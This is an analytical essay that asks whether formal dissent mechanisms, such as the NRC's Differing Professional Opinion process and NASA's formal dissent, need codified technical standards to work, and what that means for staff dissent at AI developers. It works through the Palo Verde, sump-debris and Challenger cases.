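# Whether Formal Dissent Mechanisms Need a Codified Technical Standard

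## Formal dissent and the argument that it needs a standard

A formal dissent mechanism is a written procedure through which staff can contest a decision of their own organisation. The organisation must give them a recorded response and promises not to punish them for objecting. Several US government agencies have one. The State Department set up the first in 1971, during the Vietnam War. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civilian nuclear power, followed in 1980, a year after the accident at Three Mile Island, and NASA created its current one after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. People disagree about whether such a mechanism would work inside companies that build advanced AI. One objection is that nuclear and space engineers can check their disagreements against regulations, design codes and accepted physics, while AI safety researchers have nothing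 comparable.

A hypothetical case shows how a formal dissent mechanism works. The managers of a chemical plant decide to operate a pressure vessel for two more years before its next inspection. A maintenance engineer thinks, based on corrosion readings, that the vessel's wall will be too thin by then. She argues with her supervisor and loses. She then files a formal dissent stating the decision she contests, her reasons, and what she would do instead. A senior manager who had no part in the decision reviews the dissent, perhaps with help from other engineers, and sends her a written answer.

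### What the dissenter is entitled to

The engineer might have any of four things, and it is easy to slide from one to another:

- Protection from reprisal. Nobody may fire, demote or sideline her for objecting, though her memo may still go unread.
- A right to be heard. Someone with authority must read the memo and reply, but the reply may only restate the original decision.
- A right to a decision. Someone must rule on whether the vessel is safe to run for two years, and explain the ruling.
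- A power to stop work. The vessel stays shut down because she has objected.

Existing mechanisms combine these elements differently. The NRC's Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) process lets staff contest a position the agency has already adopted. The directive governing it (NRC, 2023) bars reprisal and promises the dissenter a decision with its rationale, but gives no power to stop work. Staff must carry out tasks that follow from the final decision "even if they disagree". NASA goes a little further by usually putting a contested decision on hold, though managers may proceed if they accept responsibility for the risk.

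Dissent rights in AI are more limited. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) bars developers of the most capable AI models from retaliating against staff in risk-related jobs who disclose a catastrophic danger. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. The law gives these employees a right to be heard, but it doesn't require anyone to rule on whether they were correct. Saunders's *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* explains that the "Right to Warn" open letter from AI company staff had similarly asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.

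A dispute about retaliation can also end without resolving the underlying technical question. In *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), three former OpenAI safety employees told NPR that the company had fired them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI replied that they had mishandled sensitive information. Determining which account is correct would not show whether the employees' safety concerns were sound.

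### Dissent and whistleblowing

Dissent is a disagreement of judgement, whereas whistleblowing is a report of wrongdoing. An engineer who thinks competent people have misread corrosion data is dissenting without accusing anyone of misconduct. If she instead reported that a manager had falsified the readings, she would be whistleblowing, and the question would be what he did and whether a rule forbade it.

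Agencies handle professional dissent and allegations of misconduct separately. The NRC keeps allegations of fraud, waste, abuse and misconduct out of its differing professional opinion (DPO) process and sends them to investigators such as its inspector general. In 2018, the chairman of the federal council of inspectors general said that inspectors general "are not to settle policy disputes". The whistleblower section of Title 5 of the U.S. Code draws a similar line. It does not protect a complaint about a lawful policy decision unless the employee reasonably believes the complaint is evidence of lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". An appeals court opinion on FindLaw cites the statement in Lachance v. White, a 1999 case, that the whistleblower act "is not a weapon in arguments over policy".

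The two categories overlap in the clause about danger. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point out that laws of this kind apply based on how serious and how likely the risk is, whether or not anyone broke a rule. So an engineer who fears an explosion may be both a dissenter and a whistleblower. But the federal test is whether a disinterested observer who knew the essential facts could reasonably conclude that the danger exists, and it is unclear whether a contested forecast would meet it. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, raised this problem, saying that public health might cover some catastrophic risks from AI, but less clearly the more exotic ones, such as AI persuasion. A worried AI researcher may therefore have a serious disagreement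 but no obvious wrongdoing to report, and a dissent mechanism would fill that gap.

### Reporting channels and resolution channels

The fullest comparison of US dissent mechanisms is *Stifling Dissent* (Van Schooten and Schwellenbach, 2020), written for the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. It reviews six agencies and sorts their mechanisms into two kinds. A reporting channel brings a view to leaders, who need not decide who is right. A resolution channel must reach a conclusion on the contested question, so someone has to adjudicate, meaning weigh the parties' evidence and arguments, decide, and give reasons.

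| Agency | Channel | Kind | Use, according to POGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Department | Dissent Channel (1971) | Reporting | 5 to 10 a year |
| Agency for International Development | Direct Channel (2011) | Reporting | A handful a year at most |
| NRC | Differing Professional Opinion (1980) | Resolution | A little over 3 a year, 2010–2018 |
| NRC | Non-Concurrence Process, for documents still in draft (2006) | Resolution | Almost 15 a year, 2010–2018 |
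| Department of Energy | Differing Professional Opinion (2005) | Resolution | No figure |
| NASA | Dissenting Opinion, now Formal Dissent (after 2003) | Resolution | No central record |
| NASA | Safety Reporting System (1987) | Reporting | Almost 25 a year |
| Food and Drug Administration, drug evaluation centre | Escalation to the director, then a panel (2004) | Resolution | 2 requests for a panel in nine years, both rejected |

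POGO found that resolution channels exist mostly in agencies where the dissent is primarily technical. These channels take longer and demand more of senior managers, but are much more likely to produce an identifiable change. The State Department, by contrast, normally answers within 60 days and need not engage with the substance of the dissent. Joseph Cassidy, a diplomat who used its channel to challenge US political strategy in Iraq, recalled receiving no formal response. Much later he heard informally that his memo had merit, though not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks".

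This pattern is weak evidence that resolving a dispute depends on having something technical to check it against. It covers only six agencies, and the Department of Energy modelled its process partly on the NRC's. Disasters or near misses also prompted the NRC, NASA and Energy to act, so the pattern might reflect what happens after an accident as much as the kind of question in dispute. The resolution channels also extend beyond engineering. NRC staff may contest legal, policy and administrative positions, and NASA staff may contest any decision they judge to be against the agency's interests.

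### The argument in five premises

The case against transplanting these mechanisms to AI runs as follows.

1. A dissent mechanism must end in a decision that rests on reasons and not on rank.
2. Such a decision needs a standard, fixed beforehand, that both sides accept.
3. Nuclear regulation and spaceflight have such standards, which partly explains why their dissent processes work.
4. AI safety has none, because experts disagree about the hazards themselves.
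5. So protected dissent inside AI developers becomes noise or a veto.

A codified technical standard is a written technical requirement, in force before the dispute, against which someone can check a design or a decision. Suppose a design code sets the minimum wall thickness of a pressure vessel at 9 millimetres. An engineer and her managers can still argue about how fast the steel corrodes, but not about what counts as too thin.

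The worry is that, without an agreed test for objections, formal dissent will become either noise or a veto. It is noise if managers receive it but it does not help them tell sound objections from unsound ones, so they file every memo and carry on. It becomes a veto if objecting is enough to block a decision, whether or not anyone has upheld the objection. Managers would then halt whenever someone protests because they cannot show that the protest is mistaken.

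### What would count against each premise

Both agencies endorse something close to the demand for reasons. In *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, a seminar for engineers at NASA's Goddard centre, Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner (2023) described the process as "data-driven" and expected the dissenter to bring a well-supported argument. Older NASA training slides, *Dissenting Opinion Process*, call for "a sound rationale (not on unyielding opposition)". A senior official makes the final ruling at both agencies, so "not on rank" can only mean that the decision has to rest on the official's reasons. The premise would be in doubt if channels that never issue rulings still improved decisions, and at least one may have. In 2013 the diplomat David Holmes used the State Department's channel to criticise the department's overlapping responsibilities for Afghanistan and Pakistan. According to the award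 he later received, his message led department leaders to reassess their approach. POGO regards such cases as rare.

The argument for setting a standard in advance is that, without one, the official who decides merely adds a third opinion to the existing two, and the loser cannot tell whether she lost on the evidence or on a test that someone picked to defeat her. Counter-evidence would come from institutions, most obviously courts and expert panels, if they settle novel disputes with no specific rule to apply and the losing side still accepts their reasoning as fair. The argument would also be weaker if the parties could agree on a test after the dispute had begun. NASA has the two sides write down together the facts they agree on, and an NRC review panel starts from a summary of issues that all parties approve. Parties can therefore reach some agreement during the process, but it is unclear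 whether they could also agree on the test.

The premise about nuclear regulation and spaceflight combines three claims, and each could fail separately. The easiest to support is that written standards exist. The NRC adopts design codes by regulation. For example, a rulemaking schedule from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) includes an NRC rule approving the 2023 version of the boiler and pressure vessel code that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes. At NASA, the technical authority, a line of engineers outside project management, sets and enforces technical standards and guides dissents through the process.

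The claim that these standards decide the disputes is a separate one. Case files could contradict it if the typical dissenter argues that the standard itself is wrong, or if the rule in question takes judgement to apply, as "adequate protection" does. Leadership commitment is a rival explanation for why a dissent mechanism works. A 2013 study that the NRC commissioned pointed to it as arguably the most important factor in an effective mechanism, and leaders can be committed without a design code.

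The record is mixed on whether the processes work at all. In 2019 an NRC employee appealed the rejection of his dissent about reactor fuel, and the agency clarified its policies and thanked him. But in a 2016 survey of people who had filed a DPO, every respondent reported negative consequences, such as exclusion from meetings. These were POGO's figures for perceived retaliation in a small group, not proven cases. Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, conceded in Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) that the agency had been "pretty slow" to resolve differing views, and said that many of them were not very significant for safety. A mechanism can be slow and unpleasant to use and still reach sound decisions, so the most useful evidence would show whether the rulings were right.

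AI may already have a codified standard for some disputes. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the safety policies that twelve companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul, and noted that new legislation increasingly treats these documents as a way to hold the companies to account. In California, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a framework contains requirements specific enough for an outsider to check, then some AI disputes do have a codified standard, though the employer wrote it and a dissenter may not accept it. The claim that AI lacks a standard because experts disagree about its hazards is also open to challenge. Experts who disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe might still agree on whether a company ran a particular test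 properly. And if engineers in older industries wrote usable codes while they were still arguing about how their machines fail, disagreement about hazards would not explain the absence of a standard for AI.

The prediction that dissent without a technical standard becomes either noise or a veto resembles a worry that Transformer reports among executives, that whistleblowing channels will make their firms unmanageable. A channel with no agreed technical standard whose managers still pick out the sound objections and act on them would be evidence against the prediction of noise. A rule that lets work continue while a dissent is open, and that people follow under pressure, would be enough to counter the prediction of a veto. The NRC and NASA have such rules on paper, and neither rule mentions a design code. The volume of dissent also matters, since a company that receives five objections a year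 can investigate each one more thoroughly than a company that receives five hundred.

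## How the US nuclear regulator and NASA decide a formal dissent

The NRC's 2023 DPO directive hardly mentions written standards. It covers who reviews a dissent, in what order and by when, but not what makes a dissent correct. In two decided cases, the panels relied heavily on regulations and written guidance, but still had to settle the central question by judgement.

### From the form to the appeal

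Before filing a DPO, the submitter must normally have tried informal discussion. She then fills in a form, summarising the agency position she disagrees with and stating when the agency adopted it and which document contains it. The position must appear in a signed and dated memorandum, letter or other official record. She also explains her own view, its significance for safety, what she expects to happen if the agency does not adopt it, and the alternatives she proposes. She rates the urgency, safety significance and complexity of the issue as high, medium or low, and can name colleagues she would like on the review panel, in order of preference.

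The Differing Views Program Manager screens the form with the director of the Office of Enforcement. They turn away issues that staff are still reviewing, personnel grievances, and anything outside the NRC's jurisdiction. They don't accept anonymous submissions, though a manager can file on behalf of someone who wants to stay confidential. An employee cannot reopen an issue the process has already dealt with unless she has "significant new information". A group of subject experts called the Tiger Team can advise on whether a submission is a repeat. The bar on repeats stops one person from filing the same objection every year, but it makes the first ruling more important, and someone has to judge which new information is significant.

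During screening, the program manager may bring the submitter and the decision-maker together to seek a quick settlement. If they reach one, the submitter withdraws the differing professional opinion (DPO) and the case closes.

Otherwise the case usually goes to a panel, normally of three people, one of them from the submitter's list if she supplied one. The chair is a senior executive or senior-level adviser, normally from another office, and cannot be the submitter's supervisor or her supervisor's supervisor. As far as possible, the panel should exclude anyone who helped form the contested position. The panel meets the submitter, writes a short summary of the issues and asks her to agree to it. It must then stay within that summary. It can interview people, read records, and consult the agency's advisory committees or outside experts such as the national laboratories. It should ignore the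 submitter's qualifications and motives.

The panel reports to a decision-maker, who can reject its conclusions. The decision-maker is normally the head or deputy head of the office or region that produced the contested document, and so often rules on a challenge to their own organisation's position. The main safeguard is that the reasons for the ruling must be detailed enough for an independent reader to understand its basis.

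An employee who loses has 15 business days to appeal, and the appeal should focus on "perceived technical flaws" in the decision. It goes to the Executive Director for Operations, the agency's most senior staff official, or to the commissioners themselves if the office concerned reports directly to them. Whoever hears the appeal can review the case however they see fit, without a new panel, and there is no further appeal. Contractors can file a DPO but cannot appeal.

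| Stage | Goal, in business days |
|---|---|
| Screening | 10 |
| Attempt at a quick settlement | 10 |
| Setting up the panel | 10 |
| Panel's report | 75 |
| Decision | 30 |
| **Total** | **135** |

An appeal has its own goal of 77 business days, so a dissenter who appeals can expect to wait about ten months in total, even if everyone is on time. Urgent cases can move faster, and senior officials can approve extensions.

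### A review with no stated test

The directive calls for a "thorough and impartial review" but sets no standard for judging the two positions. The panel might ask whether the established position breaks a regulation, whether it is less safe than the submitter's alternative, or only whether a reasonable engineer could hold it. These questions can have different answers. The directive also does not specify which side should lose if the evidence is evenly balanced. The high, medium and low ratings on the form help officials decide how much effort a case deserves, not whether the submitter is right.

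A single technical test would be hard to write because the process also accepts legal, policy and administrative disputes. A panel could not use a design code to decide, for example, whether the NRC's lawyers have read a statute correctly.

The directive alone cannot show whether technical standards decide the cases. Someone who thinks dissent needs a technical standard could fairly argue that the directive has no reason to mention one, just as a court's rules of procedure do not contain the criminal law, because NRC engineers already know the regulations before they sit on a panel.

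### Objecting to a draft

NRC staff can also object before the agency has taken a position. Under the Non-Concurrence Process (NCP), which has its own directive (NRC, 2020), an employee who wrote, contributed to or must review a draft document can formally refuse to agree to it. She gives her reasons and proposes alternatives on a form, and her supervisor adds comments. She and a coordinator agree on a summary of the issues, and the coordinator evaluates the objection. A senior executive, normally the one above the manager who will sign the document, makes the final decision. There is no independent panel. There is also no fixed time limit, because the document's due date sets the schedule.

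The NCP can affect a decision more than its informality suggests. Everyone else who has to agree to the document sees the objection and the proposed response, and any of them can withdraw their agreement. The manager normally has to wait for the evaluation before signing, and can sign earlier only in rare circumstances and in coordination with the director of the Office of Enforcement. An objection can therefore delay a document, but only until managers have answered it. The employee does not have to accept the answer, and once the agency has issued the document, she can raise the same objection again as a DPO.

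The NRC's NCP directive comes closest to setting a test when it describes an employee who changes her mind and agrees to the document. She accepts that the technical content in her area is accurate, that the document fits the agency's programmes and policies, and that its overall approach is "appropriate". She can check the first two, but the third is a matter of judgement.

### The clogged sump: DPO-2008-001

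In October 2008 Ralph Architzel, a senior reactor engineer at the NRC, filed a DPO arguing that the agency was asking too much of the industry. The dispute was about how to close Generic Safety Issue 191, which concerned debris in pressurised water reactors. If a large pipe breaks in one of these reactors, the escaping water collects in a sump at the bottom of the containment building, and pumps recirculate it to cool the core. Debris from the break, such as torn insulation, could clog the screens that protect the pumps. NRC regulations require reactors to be capable of long-term cooling after such an accident. In 2004 the agency told plant owners to analyse the problem and modify their plants as necessary, and most made major changes, including new sump screens.

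Architzel, an NRC engineer, thought that these changes had dealt with the most important risks and that the agency should close the issue. Reviewers were instead asking owners for further evidence, including on chemical effects and on what happens downstream of the screens. The agency's executive director, Borchardt (2009), summarised the complaint when he ruled on Architzel's appeal in *Decision on Differing Professional Opinion Appeal Concerning Closure Process*. Although the NRC is known for its written standards, Architzel said that the "closure yardstick" had appeared only after owners had modified their plants. He also said that it piled one pessimistic assumption on another, and he wanted reviewers to judge the remaining risk as a whole.

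Eric Leeds, director of the office responsible for reactor regulation, appointed a panel of three, one of whom Architzel had proposed. In *Ad Hoc Review Panel* (Leeds, 2008), he told them to compare the established approach with Architzel's alternative, set out the pros and cons, and recommend whether to change anything. He gave them no criterion for the comparison, so they had to find their own.

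| Architzel's point | What the panel measured it against | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers focused on compliance at the expense of the underlying safety issue | The regulation on long-term cooling | Rejected: the panel presumed that compliance assures adequate safety |
| The extra demands would probably fail the analysis the NRC uses to justify new requirements for existing plants | The "backfit" rule, which calls for that analysis | Rejected: the rule has an exception for bringing plants into compliance |
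| Reviewers disregarded instructions to use realistic scenarios | Two memoranda from the commissioners | Rejected: reviewers had balanced cautious and less cautious assumptions, using engineering judgement |
| The process was inefficient | The panel's own judgement | Accepted, though the panel thought it had made plants safer |
| A different, risk-based method would be better | The panel's judgement of whether it was workable | Rejected: extremely difficult, given the uncertainties |

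The regulation established that the staff could insist on compliance, so Architzel could not win simply by showing that the remaining risk was small. But it did not specify how much evidence an owner needed to show that debris would not stop the cooling, which was his main complaint. Physical analysis did not settle that question either. The panel thought the problem was too complex and uncertain for a rigorous analysis to be accurate enough, and it described the staff's own assessment as qualitative.

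Leeds accepted the panel's main conclusions in May 2009, but told his staff to look for ways to focus on realistic scenarios. When Architzel appealed, Borchardt admitted that the NRC had adjusted its "acceptance criteria" as it learned more about how debris behaves. He thought the additions needed no separate justification because they still concerned long-term cooling. He rejected the appeal in November 2009, nearly fourteen months after the original filing, partly because of the resources that the owners and the agency had already put in. He saw "no compelling reason to change course", which in effect put the burden of proof on Architzel.

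The two sides also disagreed about what the dispute was. Architzel said on appeal that he had never accepted a statement of his concerns that described the risk of sump failure as insignificant, and that the panel's report had little to do with his DPO. Leeds had asked the panel only to invite Architzel's comments on the statement. Under the current directive, the panel seeks the submitter's agreement but can proceed if the submitter has not replied after ten business days.

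### The broken generator: Palo Verde

The DPOs decided in June 2017 came from an official who thought the NRC had been too lenient over Unit 3 of the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona. One of the unit's emergency diesel generators suffered a "catastrophic failure" during a scheduled test on 15 December 2016, according to the inspection report, NRC's *Palo Verde Nuclear Generating Station* (2017). These generators supply safety systems if the plant loses power from outside, as the NRC (2017) explained when it announced the inspection. The agency then changed the licence twice so that the reactor could keep running. The changes, Amendments 199 and 200, revised the licence's requirements for alternating-current power (NRC, *LTR-17-0038*, 2017).

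Lochbaum (2017), a critic of the agency, describes what happened next in *NRC's Decision Making*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. The licence originally let the reactor run for up to 10 days with one of its two generators unavailable. The NRC extended this limit to 21 days and then to 62. Troy Pruett, who oversaw the agency's resident inspectors in the region that includes Palo Verde, filed DPOs against both extensions, arguing that they departed from the agency's regulations, procedures and practices.

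That was something the panel could check, and it did. Lochbaum lists 18 observations from its report, several of them damaging to the staff who had approved the extensions:

- NRC guidance said that staff should not even review a request to run for more than 14 days with a generator missing. They had approved one without explaining why they set the limit aside.
- The owner's risk calculation assumed that no other safety equipment would be out of service for testing or maintenance. This conflicted with another guide.
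- Staff had used a method of review that the agency's procedures allow only for permanent changes to a licence.
- In 2015 the owner of another plant, DC Cook, had asked for 65 days and the NRC had refused. The panel could find no real difference between the two requests, and staff had cited the same guidance in both decisions.
- Staff had not independently verified the owner's risk evaluation before the first approval. The NRC had no guidance on when they should do so, or on how to judge whether such an evaluation was good enough.

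Yet Pruett lost. The panel reported that its members were "not unanimous" in concluding that staff should have approved the amendments. Lochbaum reports that the majority sided with management, which had chosen three of the four members. He could not understand why the panel decided against Pruett after finding so many reasons why he was right.

One likely explanation is that the guidance was not binding. The panel recommended that staff document and justify any departure from it, which implies that some departures are acceptable. Pruett could then be right that staff had ignored their own guidance, and the extensions could still be safe enough to approve. Whether they were safe enough was a matter of judgement, and the panel split on it. Lochbaum opposes the decision and mixes his own reading into several of the observations, but he quotes the panel's admission that it was divided directly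 from its report.

The inconsistency may have gone beyond DC Cook. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that the approval of 4 January 2017 contradicted four other NRC decisions on virtually the same issue, two of them about Palo Verde's own reactors. The group asked the agency's inspector general to investigate. If the group is right, the guidance produced inconsistent answers even in routine licensing, before anyone filed a dissent.

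### What participants complained about

The NRC reviewed both of its dissent processes in 2018. For that review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) compiled more than 400 concerns from interviews, written comments and a recent assessment. People who had filed dissents worried mainly about effectiveness, while the managers who decided them worried mainly about efficiency. Harrison called reconciling the two the project's biggest challenge, because the processes had to improve while using fewer staff hours.

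Similar complaints go back to at least 2000, when the inspector general's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* found that some DPOs had gone on for years and that staff strongly believed filing one would harm their careers. Two years later, a review team briefed the commissioners on its own interviews, according to a transcript from the NRC (2002). Panel members thought the process was a good way to evaluate differing views. Many filers felt that it had dealt adequately with their concerns, but others were very critical.

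Harrison sorted the 2018 concerns into 24 categories, such as the independence and qualifications of reviewers, the quality of reviews, trust and delay. No category is specifically for a lack of technical criteria. This may be because NRC engineers already have the criteria they need, which would support the argument that standards make the process work. But people who lose a dispute may also be quicker to blame the people who decided it than the criteria, and a category like "review quality" could include complaints about both. Harrison traced many of the biggest problems to poor interpersonal skills and a lack of conflict resolution techniques, and he recommended using someone like an ombudsman.

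The interviewees, who included the agency's top managers, largely agreed that the NRC would keep both processes even if they never changed a decision. They thought that letting staff record a differing view and get a formal response was valuable in itself. A process can do that without a technical standard. However, this is a low bar, and a process that never changed a decision would be close to what critics of dissent in AI companies mean by noise.

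Harrison also compared the NRC with other organisations. Pfizer's process focused on compliance, but he wrote that the NRC's processes were "necessarily broader than compliance". The Federal Aviation Administration limited formal objections to serious operational or legal concerns and substantive flaws in the process. The NRC's senior managers did not want a similar restriction, and preferred to accept any eligible dissent and spend less effort on the minor ones. Several of the resulting changes are now in the DPO directive, including the Tiger Team and the attempt at a quick settlement.

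The review could not establish whether the rulings were right. The agency's tracking data confirmed the complaints about delay but could not confirm or refute the others.

### NASA's separate line of authority

NASA has concentrated on who controls the requirements. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA create an independent technical engineering authority responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and for all waivers, which are permissions to proceed without meeting a requirement. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. A manager under pressure to launch on time could then no longer decide which requirements to relax.

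The board drew on the US Navy's example. After the nuclear submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy set up the SUBSAFE programme to keep submarines watertight and able to recover from flooding. SUBSAFE divides control among separate groups. A programme manager runs the budget and schedule, a technical authority sets the requirements and decides which designs are acceptable, and a safety organisation checks that the work complies. The manager can choose among the acceptable designs but cannot waive a requirement alone. The board also admired the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme for encouraging minority opinions. If nobody there offers one, managers have to do the critical examination themselves.

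NASA's current version applies across the agency, with technical authorities for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health and medicine. Each runs from specialists assigned to a project, through the NASA centre where they work, to a senior official at headquarters. Project managers answer to a separate chain of command, and both chains lead to the NASA Administrator. A project manager who wants relief from a technical requirement must get it from the requirement's owner or the owner's delegate. The manager is still responsible for the project's safety and success.

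When a decision leaves a safety risk after the engineers have done what they can, the technical authorities must concur on the technical merits, and the safety organisation must agree that the risk is acceptable. If lives are at stake, the people who would take the risk, or their representatives, must consent to it. The project manager then formally accepts the risk. These rules specify who must agree, but they don't define an acceptable risk.

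Formal dissent at NASA uses the same chains of command. A team member who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or request a formal dissent. In a dissent, the two sides write a joint paper that sets out the facts they agree on and each side's position, reasons and recommendations. They send it to the next level of management and notify the level above that. If time is short, they can present the case orally and write it up afterwards. Managers record their decision and give it to the dissenter, who can appeal one level at a time as far as the Administrator. NASA does not require an independent panel.

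An engineer at NASA who objects to waiving a requirement has an advantage over an NRC counterpart, because the NASA official responsible for the requirement has no launch schedule to meet, whereas an NRC dissent normally goes to the head of the office that took the contested position. Harrison noted NASA's separation of powers in 2018 but did not recommend copying it. He pointed out that the NRC's technical offices already made the technical decisions, while the Office of Enforcement ran the dissent programme. Under that arrangement, the office being challenged still rules on the dissent, even though another office administers the process.

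NASA's arrangement helps an engineer less if she thinks the requirement itself is too weak. She is then disagreeing with the technical authority, and the written requirement supports the authority's position. Her dissent goes up to managers who have to decide what is in NASA's best interest, a standard no more specific than anything in the NRC's directive.

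## What a written standard settles and what it leaves open

An engineer who thinks a pressure vessel violates the design code can file the same dissent form as one who thinks the code itself is too lax. A reviewer can check for a violation by measuring the vessel, but the code doesn't help the reviewer decide whether its requirements are too lax. So the value of a written standard depends on how precise it is and on what the two sides disagree about.

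### From numbers to "adequate protection"

Louis Kaplow, a legal scholar at Harvard, distinguished rules from standards by when someone decides what they require. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), he compared a ban on driving above 55 miles an hour with a ban on driving at an excessive speed. Lawmakers set the 55-mile limit before anyone drives, whereas a court decides afterwards what speed was excessive for the road and the weather.

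Engineers use the word "standard" for both kinds. A more exact name for the vaguer kind, a written requirement that needs judgement to apply, is an open-textured standard. The term comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whose *The Concept of Law* (1961) discusses a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart thought such doubts arise because rule-makers cannot foresee every case. If they never thought about toy cars, they never decided how much quiet they would give up for the children's pleasure. Every rule has some doubtful cases, but a requirement of "adequate protection" needs judgement in almost every case.

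Kaplow's analysis was mainly about cost. A precise rule is expensive to write because someone has to investigate the question in advance, but the expense is worthwhile when the same situation comes up often. Vague standards cost less to write but more to apply, so they make more sense when cases are rare and differ a lot.

A numerical limit leaves less room for interpretation than any other kind of technical standard. If a vessel's wall must be at least 9 millimetres thick, an inspector with an ultrasonic gauge can tell whether it is.

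Design codes are a little less determinate, because someone has to work out what they require in each case. For the wall of a cylindrical vessel, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' code uses the formula

t = PR / (SE − 0.6P)

where t is the minimum thickness, P the design pressure, R the inside radius, S the stress that the code allows in the steel, and E a factor for the quality of the welds. For a common steel, a pressure of 1.5 megapascals, a radius of 820 millimetres and fully inspected welds, the answer is about 9.0 millimetres. Two competent engineers with the same inputs will get the same result.

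An accepted physical model can predict what will happen, such as how fast steel corrodes, but a limit is needed to determine what is acceptable. Applying that limit often requires a model too. Suppose the vessel's wall is 10 millimetres thick today and has to last two years. If it loses 0.4 millimetres a year, it will end at 9.2 and pass. If it loses 0.6, it will end at 8.8 and fail. The two sides therefore also need a corrosion model, and readings they both trust.

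Standards written in broad terms settle the least. US nuclear law requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety. NRC rules also require plants and hospitals to keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA). People who apply these phrases have to decide what is adequate or reasonable in each case.

### Compliance, adequacy and unlisted hazards

A technical dissent can be one of three kinds. A dispute over compliance is about whether a design or decision meets a requirement, and a dispute over adequacy is about whether the requirement is good enough. In the third kind, the dissenter fears a hazard that no requirement mentions. In the case of the vessel, she might think that hydrogen is making the steel brittle, so that a wall of any thickness could crack.

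| Kind of standard | Compliance | Adequacy | Unlisted hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical limit | Usually settles it, by measurement | Cannot settle it | Cannot settle it |
| Design code | Mostly settles it, by calculation and inspection | Cannot settle it | Cannot settle it, though some codes require a search for hazards |
| Accepted physical model | Settles it together with a limit, within the range that tests cover | Can show the harm that a limit permits, but not whether to accept it | May reveal the hazard, if the model includes it |
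| Open-textured standard | Needs judgement | Gives the dissenter grounds to object, but needs judgement | Gives the dissenter grounds to object, but needs judgement |

A precise standard can settle a dispute almost mechanically, but only if the dispute is about compliance. "Adequate protection" covers all three kinds of dispute, because an engineer can also argue that a limit is inadequate or that a new hazard leaves people unprotected. However, the phrase gives the reviewer little help in deciding whether the engineer is right.

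A precise number in the engineers' code can hide a dispute over whether that number is adequate. The code calculates allowable stress by dividing the strength of the steel by a safety factor, which the society reduced from 4 to 3.5 in 1999. Under the old factor, the vessel above would have needed a wall about 10.3 millimetres thick. A 9.5-millimetre wall would therefore have violated the code one year and met it the next, even though the steel was the same. An engineer who objected to the lower factor could not have used the code to prove it inadequate.

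At Palo Verde, the written guidance settled the dispute over compliance but not whether the reactor was safe enough. In the sump case, even deciding compliance required judgement, because the rule on long-term cooling was open to interpretation.

### Challenger: a launch rule with a gap

On 27 January 1986, the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol advised NASA to wait for warmer weather. The company built the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, whose sections met at joints sealed by pairs of rubber O-rings. The engineers expected the rings to be at about 29°F (−2°C) at launch. On the coldest previous flight they had been at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had leaked past some of them. Thiokol recommended not launching below 53°F.

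Challenger's launch criteria set a minimum air temperature of 31°F but no minimum for the booster joints, according to the presidential commission's 1986 report on the accident. The air was about 36°F at liftoff, so the launch met the air temperature rule. The booster motors also had a written qualification range of 40 to 90°F, but people disagreed about what it meant. Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager, thought NASA would be launching outside the range. He testified that NASA officials took it to refer to the average temperature of the propellant, which cools slowly and was still warm enough.

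Part of the argument was about compliance, but the main problem was a hazard that the launch criteria did not cover. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall centre, objected that Thiokol was in effect proposing a new launch criterion the night before a launch, after 24 flights under the existing criteria. The written standard weakened the engineers' position, because its lack of a criterion for the joints became an argument for launching.

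The test data suggested danger but did not properly cover the forecast temperature. Thiokol had squeezed O-rings in a laboratory and released them to see how quickly they sprang back to close a gap. At 100°F, a ring stayed in contact with the surface. At 75°F, it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F, it had still not recovered when the test ended after ten minutes. But a leak had also occurred on a flight at 75°F, and Thiokol's managers concluded that the temperature data did not reliably predict a leak.

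The commission thought it would have helped to look at the full flight record. People on the call had compared only the flights with O-ring damage, in which temperature seemed to matter little. When the commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, and on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 300 chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones. Nobody could have used this record to predict exactly what would happen at 29°F, but it was a strong reason to wait, and that reason didn't depend on a written temperature limit.

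Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers and recommended launching. Before a flight, contractors normally had to show that their hardware was ready. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the commission that this time they had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". Robert Lund, the vice president who changed his recommendation, gave a similar account. With incomplete data and no set limit for the joint, whichever side had to prove its case was likely to lose. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

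A written minimum of 53°F for the joints would probably have stopped the launch, which is a point in favour of codified standards. But someone would first have had to recognise the hazard and persuade NASA to write the limit, and the engineers were trying to do both in one evening. In 1985, after serious O-ring damage on another flight, Mulloy had placed a formal written constraint on further launches, but he then waived it repeatedly.

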